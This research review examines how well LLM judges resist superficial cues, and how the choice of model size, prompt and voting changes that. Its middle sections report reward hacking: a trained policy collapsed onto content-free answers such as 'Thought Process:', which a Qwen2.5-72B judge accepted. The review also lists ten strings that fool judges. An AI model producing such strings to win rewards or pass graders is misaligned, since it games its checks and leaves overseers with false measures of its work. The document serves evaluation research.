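# Robustness of LLM judges across model size, prompt wording and inference-time methods

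## What an LLM judge does and how its robustness is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the answers of other models, or picks the better of two. Human graders do this well but are slow and expensive, and a program that searches an answer for the right string misses correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed strong language models as a cheap substitute for human raters of chatbots. By July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) described automatic grading, "often by an LLM", as increasingly central to how organisations compare AI capabilities.

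Superficial cues, which are features unrelated to an answer's quality, can change an LLM judge's verdict. An answer may win because it comes first, because it is longer, or because a note beside it claims that an expert approved it. In the extreme case, a judge accepts an answer with no content, such as a single colon. Researchers disagree about whether a larger model, a different prompt or more computation makes a judge less susceptible to these cues, partly because they measure susceptibility differently.

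### Two judging formats

In reference-based grading, the judge receives a question, a known correct answer (the reference) and a response, and outputs YES if the response matches the reference and NO if it does not. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) gives a trivia example that asks which Australian Roger Federer beat to win his first Wimbledon singles title in 2003. The reference is "Mark Philippoussis", so a response with that name is correct and "Lleyton Hewitt" would be wrong. The judge only has to recognise whether the two answers mean the same thing, which it can do without knowing about tennis. The comparison is harder when the answers are formulas or whole paragraphs.

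The instructions given to a judge can be quite strict. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) instructed general-purpose models to compare only the final answers, ignore differences in formatting, and output NO if the response is unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. Under these instructions, a judge should output NO when the response is only a colon.

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers and outputs A, B or, in most versions, a tie. It has no reference answer, so it has to supply its own standard of quality. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asks for three ways this affects daily life. Assistant A repeats three times that the money supply increases, while Assistant B discusses interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, the judge, called B's answer more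 helpful and detailed.

In a third format, called single-answer or pointwise grading, the judge gives a single answer a score. The template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, uses a scale from 1 to 10. The judge usually has no reference answer, although an evaluator can add one.

### Where the verdicts go

Many public benchmarks consist of a fixed set of prompts and a judge. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, and the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and Arena-Hard has 500. In both, the judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model, and the tested model's score is its share of wins.

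Verdicts also serve as rewards in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a question several times and a checker marks each attempt. If the checker is an LLM judge, YES becomes a reward of 1 and NO a reward of 0. A common training algorithm, GRPO, then makes the attempts that scored above their group's average more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that this procedure amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including its mistakes. A judge's errors affect a benchmark score in proportion to how often they occur, but during training they can become more frequent as the model learns to produce answers the judge wrongly accepts.

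### What an evaluator can change without retraining

The first choice is the model. Evaluators commonly compare models in a size ladder, which all come from one family and generation and differ mainly in parameter count. Switching to a newer release or another company's model changes much more than size.

The prompt is the next choice. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses two short pairwise prompts that ask for the same decision. One asks for exactly one label, and the other tells the judge to think step by step before giving its verdict. The prompts also differ in tone and framing, which is typical because most prompt changes alter more than one thing.

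Finally, an evaluator can use more computation for each verdict. With step-by-step (chain-of-thought) prompting, the evaluator instructs the judge to write out its reasoning before the verdict. A reasoning model is trained to produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers, even without such an instruction.

Collecting repeated verdicts is another way to use more computation, and the results depend on how the model picks its words. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens those probabilities before the software draws a token. If a judge gives YES a probability of 60% and NO 40% at temperature 1, the probability of YES rises to about 69% at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, in this case YES, which is called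 greedy decoding. A greedy verdict is the same whether the model gave it a probability of 60% or 99%.

A majority vote samples several verdicts on the same input, normally at a temperature above zero so that they can differ, and keeps the most frequent. If the only possible verdicts are YES and NO and the number of votes is odd, one verdict always gets more than half. With three labels, there may be no majority. Seven votes, for example, can split three, two and two. Inspect, the evaluation software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can either keep the most frequent grade or require more than half the votes. It also supports a panel of different models instead of repeated samples from one.

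The judge configuration consists of all these settings and the parser, which extracts the verdict from the judge's text. If a judge reaches its length limit before giving a verdict, the parser finds none, so the configuration needs a preset rule for such cases. Counting them as NO makes the judge look stricter than it is. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) treats the judge as a measuring instrument because accuracy alone does not identify why a score moves after a change of judge.

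### False positives, true positives and the judge that rejects nearly everything

For a judge that accepts or rejects answers, each verdict falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a correct answer that the judge accepts and a false negative (FN) a correct answer that it rejects. A false positive (FP) is a wrong answer that it accepts and a true negative (TN) a wrong answer that it rejects. Two rates follow from the counts:

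true positive rate: TPR = TP / (TP + FN)

false positive rate: FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

The denominators matter. The true positive rate concerns correct answers only, the false positive rate wrong answers only, and so neither depends on how many of each the test happens to contain. Their difference is Youden's J:

J = TPR − FPR

*The Dutch Draw* (2022) traces the statistic to Youden, who introduced it in 1950 to summarize a diagnostic test's performance in one number. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. A negative value means the judge accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones.

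Suppose judge A accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, while judge B accepts 40% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. A has the higher J, 0.85 against 0.38, because B rejects 60% of correct answers. Someone who looked only at false positives would conclude that B is five times as robust. By that measure, even a judge that outputs NO to every input would be perfect, with a false positive rate of zero, although it would be useless because it never accepts a correct answer.

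A natural test of robustness contains only bad answers, such as responses consisting of a single colon. The right verdict is then always NO, so the test cannot distinguish a judge that recognizes bad answers from one that has become more likely to reject any answer. Telling them apart requires grading correct answers too, under the same configuration.

There is a reason to care about J in particular. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, consider a model that truly passes a share x of its tasks. The judge will report a pass rate of

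TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x)

so a true gap between two models shrinks by the factor J. If one model passes 60% of tasks and another 40%, judge A reports a gap of 17 points and judge B a gap of 7.6. Gupta and Joshi give the equivalent result for training: on average, a correct response earns J more reward than a wrong one.

Both results assume that the judge's error rates are the same whichever answers it grades. That assumption fails when superficial cues affect the judge, because one model's answers may contain the cue and another's may not. J also doesn't show how a judge's errors divide between rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones. A third judge that accepted 85% of correct answers and no wrong ones would match A's J of 0.85 but be much safer as a training reward. A report of J should therefore include the true and false positive rates and describe the wrong answers used to measure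 the false positive rate. The same judge can have very different false positive rates on ordinary mistakes and on content-free answers.

### Accuracy and Cohen's kappa

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, and unlike J it moves with the mix of answers. Cohen's kappa starts from the share of items on which two graders agree, say the judge and a human, and corrects it for agreement that would arise by chance:

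κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected if each grader assigned labels at random in its usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The measures for judges A and B, with the true labels as the second grader, are as follows.

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 95% | 40% |
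| False positive rate | 10% | 2% |
| Youden's J | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Accuracy, half of the answers correct | 92.5% | 69.0% |
| Accuracy, a tenth of the answers correct | 90.5% | 92.2% |
| Kappa, half of the answers correct | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Kappa, a tenth of the answers correct | 0.62 | 0.47 |

When only a tenth of the answers are correct, B overtakes A on accuracy because NO is usually right. A still has the higher kappa, but it falls from 0.85 to 0.62 even though the judge has not changed. Kappas from test sets with different shares of correct answers are therefore not comparable.

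Thakur and colleagues point out that kappa also calculates chance agreement from each grader's own label proportions, so it adjusts for part of the difference between graders that it should measure. They use the closely related Scott's pi, which pools the two graders' proportions before calculating chance agreement. Kappa's usefulness also depends on how reliable the second grader is. Zhao and colleagues compute kappa against both human and GPT-4o verdicts, and a high value against GPT-4o means that two models agree, possibly on the same mistakes.

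### Flip rate

Pairwise comparison often has no certain right answer, which rules out false positive rates. Researchers can still change something irrelevant and count how many verdicts change with it:

flip rate = verdicts that change / inputs judged both ways

The irrelevant change may be the order of the two answers, the wording of the instructions or the presence of a cue. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) defines a position flip as a change in which answer the judge prefers when the order is swapped. A judge that outputs "A" in both orders has therefore flipped, because "A" stands for a different answer each time. Zheng and colleagues report consistency, the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same after the swap. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) keeps the answers in place and swaps their labels, for example labels that attribute one answer to a human and the other to a language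 model.

Definitions vary enough between papers to make comparing their results risky. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) counts harmful flips, cases the judge gets right without the cue but wrong with it, as a share of all the cases it gets right without the cue. This rate measures the harm a cue does but, as the paper notes, hides the effect on overall accuracy. If a judge gets 60 of 100 items right without the cue and 12 of those wrong with it, the harmful flip rate is 20%. But if the cue also corrects 12 of the other 40, accuracy stays at 60%.

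*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) compares every pair of repeated runs of the same prompt. The flip rate for an item is the share of pairs that disagree. Ten runs form 45 pairs, so if eight runs favour one answer and two favour the other, 16 pairs disagree and the flip rate is about 36%. A change from a win to a tie counts as much as a full reversal. Repeated runs matter because hosted models do not always return the same verdict to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, so some flips happen without any cue.

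A judge can have a low flip rate without being accurate, just as it can have a low false positive rate without being accurate. A judge that always outputs NO never flips, and neither does one that calls every pair a tie.

### Ordinary accuracy, robustness and two kinds of error

Accuracy on ordinary answers and robustness to cues are separate properties. Yang and colleagues place accuracy and kappa under the validity of the judgement, and flips caused by order or padding under robustness to bias. A judge could grade 95% of ordinary answers correctly and still accept every answer that is just a colon. If the test set contains no such answers, the judge's accuracy will not reflect the fault. A judge might also ignore every cue but grade poorly because it cannot follow the mathematics.

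Errors also differ in whether they recur. A random error comes and goes when the judge sees the same input again, while a systematic error appears on most repetitions. Majority voting reduces random errors but makes systematic ones more frequent, because it tends to select the verdict the judge gives most often. If each verdict on an input has a 30% chance of being wrong, the majority of five independent votes is wrong about 16% of the time. If a cue raises that chance to 90%, the majority is wrong about 99% of the time.

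*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors slightly differently. It defines an error as random if, among answers that are equally right or wrong, it is equally likely whatever the question or response, and as systematic if its likelihood depends on either, for instance on a keyword. The two definitions mostly agree, but they differ on a cue that fools the judge three times in ten. The resulting error is systematic by the second definition, although a vote would usually cancel it.

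Error rates alone do not show which kind of error a judge makes. Suppose one judge accepts a random tenth of wrong answers, while another accepts exactly the wrong answers that open with the word "Solution", which are also a tenth of the total. The two judges have the same false positive rate, and if they accept correct answers at the same rate, they also have the same J. When the judges are used as a training reward, the first judge's random errors give the model no pattern to learn. The second judge rewards a single word, and once the model has learned to write it every time, the false positive rate rises from 10% to 100%.

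## Content-free answers and judges from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

In a real training run, a policy (the model being trained) collapsed onto a couple of words. Zhao and colleagues were training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters, on 30,000 questions with reference answers. The policy wrote four answers to each question, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted or rejected each one. The judge was from the same family and had about ten times as many parameters. Early in the run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and stayed that short. The policy's output probabilities also moved sharply away from those of the starting model.

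After training, the researchers gave the policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." Most of the remaining answers were variants of that sentence. Qwen2.5-72B marked about 90% of these outputs as correct.

The collapse is less surprising when the rewards are compared. If a policy tried to answer every question, solved 60% of them and was graded perfectly, its average reward would be 0.6. A two-word answer with no content received about 0.9, so switching to it was a large improvement in reward, the only measure the training algorithm had.

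The judge's weakness is probably only part of the explanation, because the policy also has to produce the string. When Zhao and colleagues later tested fixed strings, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the bare word "Solution" slightly more often than "Thought process:" (82% versus 79%, averaged over five benchmarks). The policy had still converged on "Thought Process:", perhaps because its answers already opened that way more often than with "Solution". This would fit Gupta and Joshi's argument that a false positive becomes exploitable only if the policy produces its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

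Other groups have seen similar collapses, which makes a fluke less likely. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a policy learned on its own during training to fool a model-based verifier with empty symbols and gibberish. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study in which five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs that became fixed within about 170 steps. The other five runs did not collapse, so a judge with this weakness makes the failure likely but not certain.

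### Ten strings, five benchmarks

To find out whether the problem was peculiar to one judge, Zhao and colleagues took the policy out of the experiment and gave judges a fixed set of content-free answers. There were ten:

- four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark (a full stop, a comma or a colon)
- three were English openers: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Solution"
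- three were the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish

The researchers used each of the ten strings as the answer to every question in five test sets. Multi-subject RLVR has 6,000 questions from many academic subjects, and a sample of 5,000 open-domain reasoning questions came from NaturalReasoning. The other three sets are mathematical: GSM8K (1,319 grade-school word problems), MATH (5,000 harder school problems) and AIME (933 problems from a US olympiad-level contest, 1983 to 2024). The five sets total 18,252 questions, so each judge gave 182,520 verdicts.

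In one example, Ali has $21 and Leila gives him half of her $100. The question asks how much Ali now has, the reference answer is 71, and the response is "Solution". A judge can see, without doing the sum, that this response contains no number.

All the general-purpose judges received the strict prompt, which tells a judge to output NO if a response is unclear or incomplete. They used greedy decoding and gave one verdict per input. Verifiers that other groups had trained for grading kept their own prompts, so comparing them with the general-purpose judges mixes the effects of model and prompt.

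Every response in this test is wrong, so the share of YES verdicts is the false positive rate. The table gives this rate as a percentage, averaged over the ten strings. The last column gives the highest rate for any one string on any one benchmark.

| Judge | Multi-subject | Natural-Reasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Overall average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51 | 62 | 88 | 79 | 54 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
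| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 | 15 | 13 | 22 | 4 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 66 | 77 | 83 | 88 | 89 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 55 | 83 | 79 | 86 | 82 | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 20 | 22 | 17 | 4 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| o1 | 1 | 5 | 18 | 6 | 0 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 | 3 | 5 | 26 | 28 | 12.4 | 57.7 |

The overall average gives each benchmark equal weight. Weighting by the number of questions would put Qwen2.5-72B at about 65%, so the choice of weighting matters little for that judge.

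Meta's two LLaMA models accepted roughly four out of five content-free answers. The three commercial models accepted far fewer, but all of them still accepted some. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had the lowest average acceptance rate, yet it accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as the answer to 37.3% of the GSM8K questions.

### The average hides a lot

The choice of benchmark can reverse the ranking of the judges. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 2.6% of content-free answers on NaturalReasoning, the lowest rate of the seven judges, but 28.2% on AIME, about seven times the rate of Qwen2.5-7B. o1 showed the opposite pattern, with its highest rate on the easiest mathematics and a rate near zero on the hardest. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to choosing a judge for contest mathematics.

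The choice of string matters just as much. On AIME, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Solution" for 90.9% of questions but its Japanese equivalent for only 12.9%. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted a comma 0.3% of the time and "Let's solve this problem step by step." 53.6% of the time. Changing "Solution" to "The solution" lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate on GSM8K from 40.1% to 7.6%.

Zhao and colleagues write that openers usually cause more false positives than punctuation. This is true of GPT-4o but not of every judge. Claude 4 Sonnet's highest false-positive rate on MATH, 57.7%, came from a blank space, and LLaMA3-70B accepted a blank space more often than any of the English openers on all five benchmarks. No single ranking of the strings by false-positive rate seems to hold across judges.

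This makes the average somewhat arbitrary. Four of the ten strings are the same word in different languages, and judges tended to reject the Japanese one. Replacing it with another English opener would have raised most of the averages.

For a judge that supplies training rewards, the worst case is arguably the more useful figure, since a policy needs only one string that works. General-Verifier, one of the specially trained graders, shows how far the two can diverge. Its overall average was 9.7%, lower than GPT-4o's. But it accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of AIME questions, and a blank space on 66.8% of MATH questions. The same judge accepted "Solution" on 0.1% of AIME questions, so a test that happened to use only that string would have found almost nothing wrong. (Judges that Zhao and colleagues retrained themselves, on truncated answers labelled as wrong, stayed near zero throughout.)

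### The size ladder

Oddly, the table shows that Qwen2.5-72B was far easier to fool than Qwen2.5-7B. To investigate, Zhao and colleagues ran the same test on seven Qwen2.5-Instruct models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (0.5B to 72B).

The false positive rate was lowest at 0.5B, rose sharply at 1.5B and 3B, fell at 7B and 14B, and rose again at 32B and 72B. Zhao and colleagues report the same general pattern on all five benchmarks and for all ten strings.

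The researchers did not publish true positive rates for the judges of different sizes, and a low false positive rate means little without them. They did measure how well each model grades ordinary answers. They drew 500 questions from each benchmark, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer all 2,500, and computed Cohen's kappa between each judge's verdicts and GPT-4o's. Five of the researchers also graded 500 of these answers by majority vote, without using language models. The researchers also ran the judges on VerifyBench, a public set of labelled answers for testing graders.

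| Qwen2.5 judge | False positives on content-free answers | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with humans | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | lowest | 0.10 | 0.10 | 55% |
| 1.5B | high | 0.83 | 0.83 | 84% |
| 3B | high | 0.81 | 0.82 | 88% |
| 7B | low (12.6%) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 89% |
| 14B | low | 0.92 | 0.88 | 92% |
| 32B | higher again | 0.90 | 0.88 | 93% |
| 72B | higher again (66.8%) | 0.89 | 0.88 | 94% |

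The 0.5B model should not count as robust, because its kappa of 0.10 means that its verdicts on ordinary answers were barely related to those of GPT-4o or the human graders. On a set where half of the answers are correct, kappa equals Youden's J, so a kappa of 0.10 would mean that the judge accepts correct answers only ten percentage points more often than wrong ones.

On the ordinary answers, the parser found a verdict in all of the 0.5B model's outputs, so missing verdicts can't explain its result either. The model followed the output format but could not do the comparison. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it matches text literally and outputs NO whenever the response and the reference look different. It would then reject a colon for almost any reference answer, but it would also reject correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. This is a reasonable guess, and it would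 be easy to check by comparing the model's true positive rate on exact copies of the reference with its rate on paraphrases.

The 14B model is a much better candidate for real robustness, because it has a low rate of accepting content-free answers and the highest agreement with GPT-4o in the family. The case for the 7B model is a little weaker. Its kappa with humans, 0.80, is slightly below that of the 1.5B and 3B models, although with 500 answers a gap of two or three hundredths could easily be chance. The 7B model differs from the smaller ones mainly in accepting fewer content-free answers.

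That comparison also casts some doubt on Zhao and colleagues' explanation for the rise at 1.5B and 3B. They propose that these models can detect a rough similarity in meaning but cannot verify details, so they output YES too readily. If this were a general habit, it should also hurt their grading of ordinary wrong answers, but they agree with human graders about as well as the 7B model does. It seems more likely that these models have a specific problem with responses that contain no answer, though only separate true and false positive rates on ordinary answers could settle this.

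The 72B model has the highest VerifyBench accuracy of the seven models but accepts two thirds of the content-free answers. An evaluator who chose a judge on ordinary accuracy alone would choose this one. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution, and so overlook the response.

### How far the curve generalises

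Sampling error is too small to explain the 54-point gap between the 7B and 72B models. The standard error of a rate near 50% is about 0.7 percentage points with the 5,000 MATH questions and about 1.6 points with the 933 AIME questions. The curve might still look different with another model family, other strings or another prompt, and testing more questions would not settle that.

LLaMA3, the only other family with two sizes in the experiment, does not reproduce the curve. The 8B model accepted 76.9% of content-free answers and the 70B model 80.6%. The larger model is slightly worse, as in the Qwen family, but neither size is safe, though LLaMA3 might have a low point somewhere between 8B and 70B. LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are almost the same size but differ by 64 percentage points, which is more than the gap between the 7B and 72B Qwen models. An evaluator who chose a judge of about 7 or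 8 billion parameters because of the Qwen results could therefore end up with one of the worst judges in the study.

Gupta and Joshi found that, of the 46 surveyed studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Patterns in that literature may therefore be partly specific to Qwen.

The choice of test strings could also make Qwen2.5-72B look worse than smaller models in its family. Three of the strings, "Thought process:", "Solution" and "Let's solve this problem step by step.", are openers that the collapsed policy produced while it was being trained with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The punctuation strings allow a rough check, since the researchers did not list them among the openers from that run. On the blank space and three punctuation marks alone, the 72B model still accepted about 63% and the 7B model about 14%, compared with about 80% and 17% on the three English openers. The openers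 may therefore exaggerate the gap somewhat, but it remains without them.

Testing a judge on ten fixed strings is useful, but a judge that rejects all ten may also accept other strings, and a policy in training keeps changing its outputs until something works. As Gupta and Joshi note, almost all published error rates for verifiers come from fixed sets of outputs, and such audits may understate how often a policy finds a false positive it can exploit.

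The comparison across model sizes also uses a single prompt with greedy decoding. In further experiments, Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between the 7B and 72B judges changed considerably when they removed the question from the prompt, or when they asked for step-by-step reasoning and took a majority vote. The curve therefore describes seven judge configurations, and the same models might compare differently under another prompt. The models may also differ in more than parameter count, although models in one family are more alike than models from different companies.

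Some independent evidence suggests that greater size does not protect a judge in reference-based grading. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested whether judges stick to the supplied reference answer when researchers have swapped it for another one. Vulnerability did not shrink systematically with size. Qwen2.5-32B was more vulnerable than Qwen2.5-7B, and in the newer Qwen3 generation the 30B model was more vulnerable than the 4B model. These results loosely support the upper half of the curve, where larger models also did worse. They are not evidence about the rise at 1.5B and 3B, and the cue is too different for the numbers to be comparable.

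### Evidence on newer judges

All the judges in the main table date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates above should not be taken as those of the best models at the end of 2026. But older models remain in use. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) used Qwen2.5-72B to grade programming answers against a reference. For one damaged model, the judge accepted 60.56% of the answers that were not valid Python, compared with 83.35% of those that were. This is a milder failure than accepting a colon as an answer, because nearly all of the invalid programs contained a mismatched closing bracket and many may have been sensible apart from that. But a program that cannot run is still a wrong answer, and the judge was given the full text.

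Nobody appears to have repeated the ten-string test on 2026 models of different sizes. There are only a couple of small checks, which researchers ran while validating a grader for some other purpose.

The more comparable test is in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), which used gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as a reference-based grader. The grader received 100 empty answers: 40 to questions from the science benchmark GPQA, 30 to AIME problems and 30 to MATH problems. It wrongly accepted three, two on AIME and one on MATH. It made no mistakes on the correct answers in the same test, so it was not simply rejecting everything. The Qwen ladder lacks this control. The result is encouraging but does not isolate a cause, because the grader was told to reject placeholders and incomplete answers, reasons before answering, and comes from another company. With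 only 100 cases, the true rate of wrong acceptances could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 8%. The test did not include openers such as "Thought process:", which fooled GPT-4o most often.

*HandsOnAid* (2026) used four stronger judges, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to score first-aid advice against a reference answer and a rubric. The researchers mixed 45 control answers in with the real ones, including some that only told the user to call emergency services and some that sounded clear but were unhelpful. All four judges scored every control answer in the intended range. But these controls are closer to vague answers than to empty ones, and the ranges were fairly generous. A clear but unhelpful answer could receive up to 3, while the reference answer had to receive 4 or 5.

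Very low error rates on ordinary answers do not show that a judge will reject content-free ones. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), Claude Opus with a reference answer accepted only 0.1% of wrong answers to questions about solar cells and rejected 2.3% of correct ones, but all 4,530 answers were ordinary ones written by AI systems. Qwen2.5-72B also agreed well with human graders on ordinary answers, with a kappa of 0.88, yet it accepted a colon as the answer to nine out of ten GSM8K questions.

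## Do larger judges answer the question themselves?

Together, Zhao and colleagues' guesses about individual Qwen2.5 models suggest a tentative explanation of the size curve, that judges of different sizes follow the same grading instruction in different ways. The 0.5B judge may match answers literally, the 1.5B and 3B judges may match them roughly, and the 7B and 14B judges may compare them carefully and not say YES if the match is doubtful. The 32B and 72B judges may solve the question themselves.

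Solving the question can make a judge worse because the judge may compare its own answer, rather than the response, with the reference. In the problem about Ali's money, the reference is 71 and the response is "Solution". The judge should compare "Solution" with 71. If it works out 71 itself and matches that to the reference, it outputs YES without using the response, and it would do the same if the response were a single colon.

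The idea comes from Zhao and colleagues, who sometimes saw Claude 4 solve the question and compare the reference with its own solution. They rarely saw other models do this, so self-solving is a conjecture for the large Qwen models, and they leave the mechanism to future work. A later survey, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), calls self-solving the "root cause" of the vulnerability, a much stronger claim than the original.

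The standard prompt asks for only YES or NO, so Qwen2.5-72B would have to solve each problem without writing any working. That is plausible for some grade-school problems but hardly for most contest problems, and the model still accepted 54.0% of content-free answers on AIME. A looser version of the hypothesis is that the judge outputs YES because the reference looks like a plausible answer to the question. The judge would still be assessing the reference instead of the response, but it would not need to solve the problem.

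### Removing the question

Zhao and colleagues deleted the question from the prompt so that the judge could not solve it. They also deleted the opening words "Given a problem" but kept the rest of the instructions. They then repeated the ten-string test on the 72B and 7B models. The table gives the average percentage of content-free answers that each judge accepted.

| Benchmark | 72B, with question | 72B, without | 7B, with question | 7B, without |
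|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 50.1 | 15.2 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 0.7 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 2.8 | 22.1 | 6.1 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |

Without the question, the 72B model never output YES in 22,520 verdicts on GSM8K and AIME. On MATH, it output YES less often than the 7B model. Removing the question therefore eliminated the larger judge's disadvantage in mathematics.

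On NaturalReasoning, however, removing the question barely changed the gap between the two models, which was 47 percentage points with the question and 48 without it. Self-solving can't explain the gap when there is no question to solve, so something else must lead the 72B model to accept half of these empty answers. The judge may be mistaking the reference answer for the response because references in this set are often long, but they are often long in Multi-subject RLVR too, and the 72B model's acceptance rate there fell to 4.9%.

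Zhao and colleagues describe the effect of removing the question as especially pronounced in large models. This is true in percentage points, partly because the 72B model started with a higher false positive rate. The proportional reductions are mixed. On MATH, removing the question eliminated 96% of the 72B model's false positives and 72% of the 7B model's. On NaturalReasoning, it eliminated only 20% of the 72B model's and 85% of the 7B model's.

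The experiment also lacks a basic control. Zhao and colleagues report only false positive rates for the shorter prompt, with no true positive rates, kappas or VerifyBench scores, so the 72B judge may have started to reject every answer on GSM8K. That seems unlikely, because a judge can easily match one number to another without the question, but the researchers could easily have checked. They already had GPT-4o's verdicts on 500 ordinary GSM8K answers, and could have had the judge grade those answers again with the question removed.

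Even if the true positive rate did not drop, the cause would remain unclear. Deleting the question also makes the prompt shorter and simpler, and leaves only the response and the reference to compare. With the question included, the judge may have missed an almost invisible response between a long question and a reference that answered it. The researchers tested only two sizes, so their results don't show whether removing the question would flatten the whole curve, including the rise at 1.5B and 3B, which the hypothesis explains differently.

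### Do judges accept more empty answers to easy questions?

The strict version of the hypothesis makes a prediction that Zhao and colleagues did not test, although their published figures allow a rough check. Suppose the judge can solve a share s of the questions. It accepts a content-free answer with probability a when it can solve the question and b when it can't. Then

false positive rate = s · a + (1 − s) · b

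If self-solving fully explained the false positives, a would be 1 and b would be 0, so the false positive rate would equal the share of questions the judge can solve. Easy benchmarks would then produce more false positives than hard ones.

Qwen2.5-72B fits this hypothesis well, and the rates for GPT-4o and o1 also fall as the mathematics gets harder. But from GSM8K to AIME, the rate rises from 83.4% to 89.1% for LLaMA3-70B and from 4.7% to 28.2% for Claude 4. The Claude 4 result is a particular problem because that model prompted the hypothesis.

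Differences in solving ability clearly don't explain the differences between judges on AIME. LLaMA3-8B accepted 82.0% of content-free answers there, though it is very unlikely to solve close to that share of the problems. The reasoning model o1 is surely better at contest mathematics, yet it accepted 0.4%.

The prediction does better when judges reason step by step. Zhao and colleagues also ran two Qwen and two LLaMA judges with step-by-step prompts and five votes, and all four accepted fewer content-free answers as difficulty rose. LLaMA3-70B reversed its earlier order, accepting 96.7% on GSM8K, 82.8% on MATH and about 57% on AIME. Perhaps judges do solve the question themselves, but this matters mostly when they write out their reasoning. If so, it would poorly explain a curve measured with one-word verdicts. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the benchmarks also differ in more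 than difficulty.

### Later evidence on judges that use their own knowledge

*Judging Against the Reference* tests this more directly by replacing true reference answers with false ones. It pairs each true or false reference with a candidate answer that either matches it or doesn't, and asks the judge to go by the reference. The false answers are random names or values of the same type as the true ones. The table shows how often two Qwen2.5 judges accepted the candidate on 1,000 factual questions from NQ-Open.

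| Reference | Candidate answer | Right verdict | 7B accepts | 72B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Accept | 96.5% | 99.7% |
| True | False | Reject | 0.6% | 11.9% |
| False | True | Reject | 1.4% | 35.4% |
| False | Same false answer | Accept | 50.0% | 74.9% |

Pairing a true reference with a false candidate comes closest to the content-free test. A judge that only checked the reference against its own knowledge would accept nearly all of these candidates. The 72B model accepted far more of them than the 7B model, as the hypothesis predicts, but it still rejected 88%, so it evidently uses the response when the response has content. If the proposed mechanism operates at all, it probably does so only when the response contains nothing to compare.

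When the reference was false and the candidate was true, the 72B model often relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference. The effect was much larger on the science questions of SciQ, where the 72B model accepted 77% of such candidates and the 7B model accepted 4%. This is good evidence that the larger judge uses its own answer to the question. But here it compares that answer with the response, whereas the explanation for content-free answers requires it to ignore the response.

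The last row of the table conflicts with the third stage of the hypothesis, in which 7B and 14B judges carefully compare the candidate with the reference. The 7B model rejected half of the candidates that agreed with the supplied reference, apparently because both the candidate and the reference were false. So the smaller judge also uses its own knowledge, but mostly to reject candidates. The 72B model accepted more candidates in all four rows, so some of its false positives may simply reflect a greater tendency to output YES.

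The researchers also took questions that a judge answered wrongly and used its own wrong answer as the reference. The loss of accuracy then almost vanished, which suggests that the loss comes from conflict with the judge's beliefs rather than from altered references in general. The judge's written reasoning sometimes shows this conflict. In one example, the question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and both the altered reference and the candidate answer are Bing Russell. The judge writes that the correct answer should be Shere Khan and marks the candidate incorrect.

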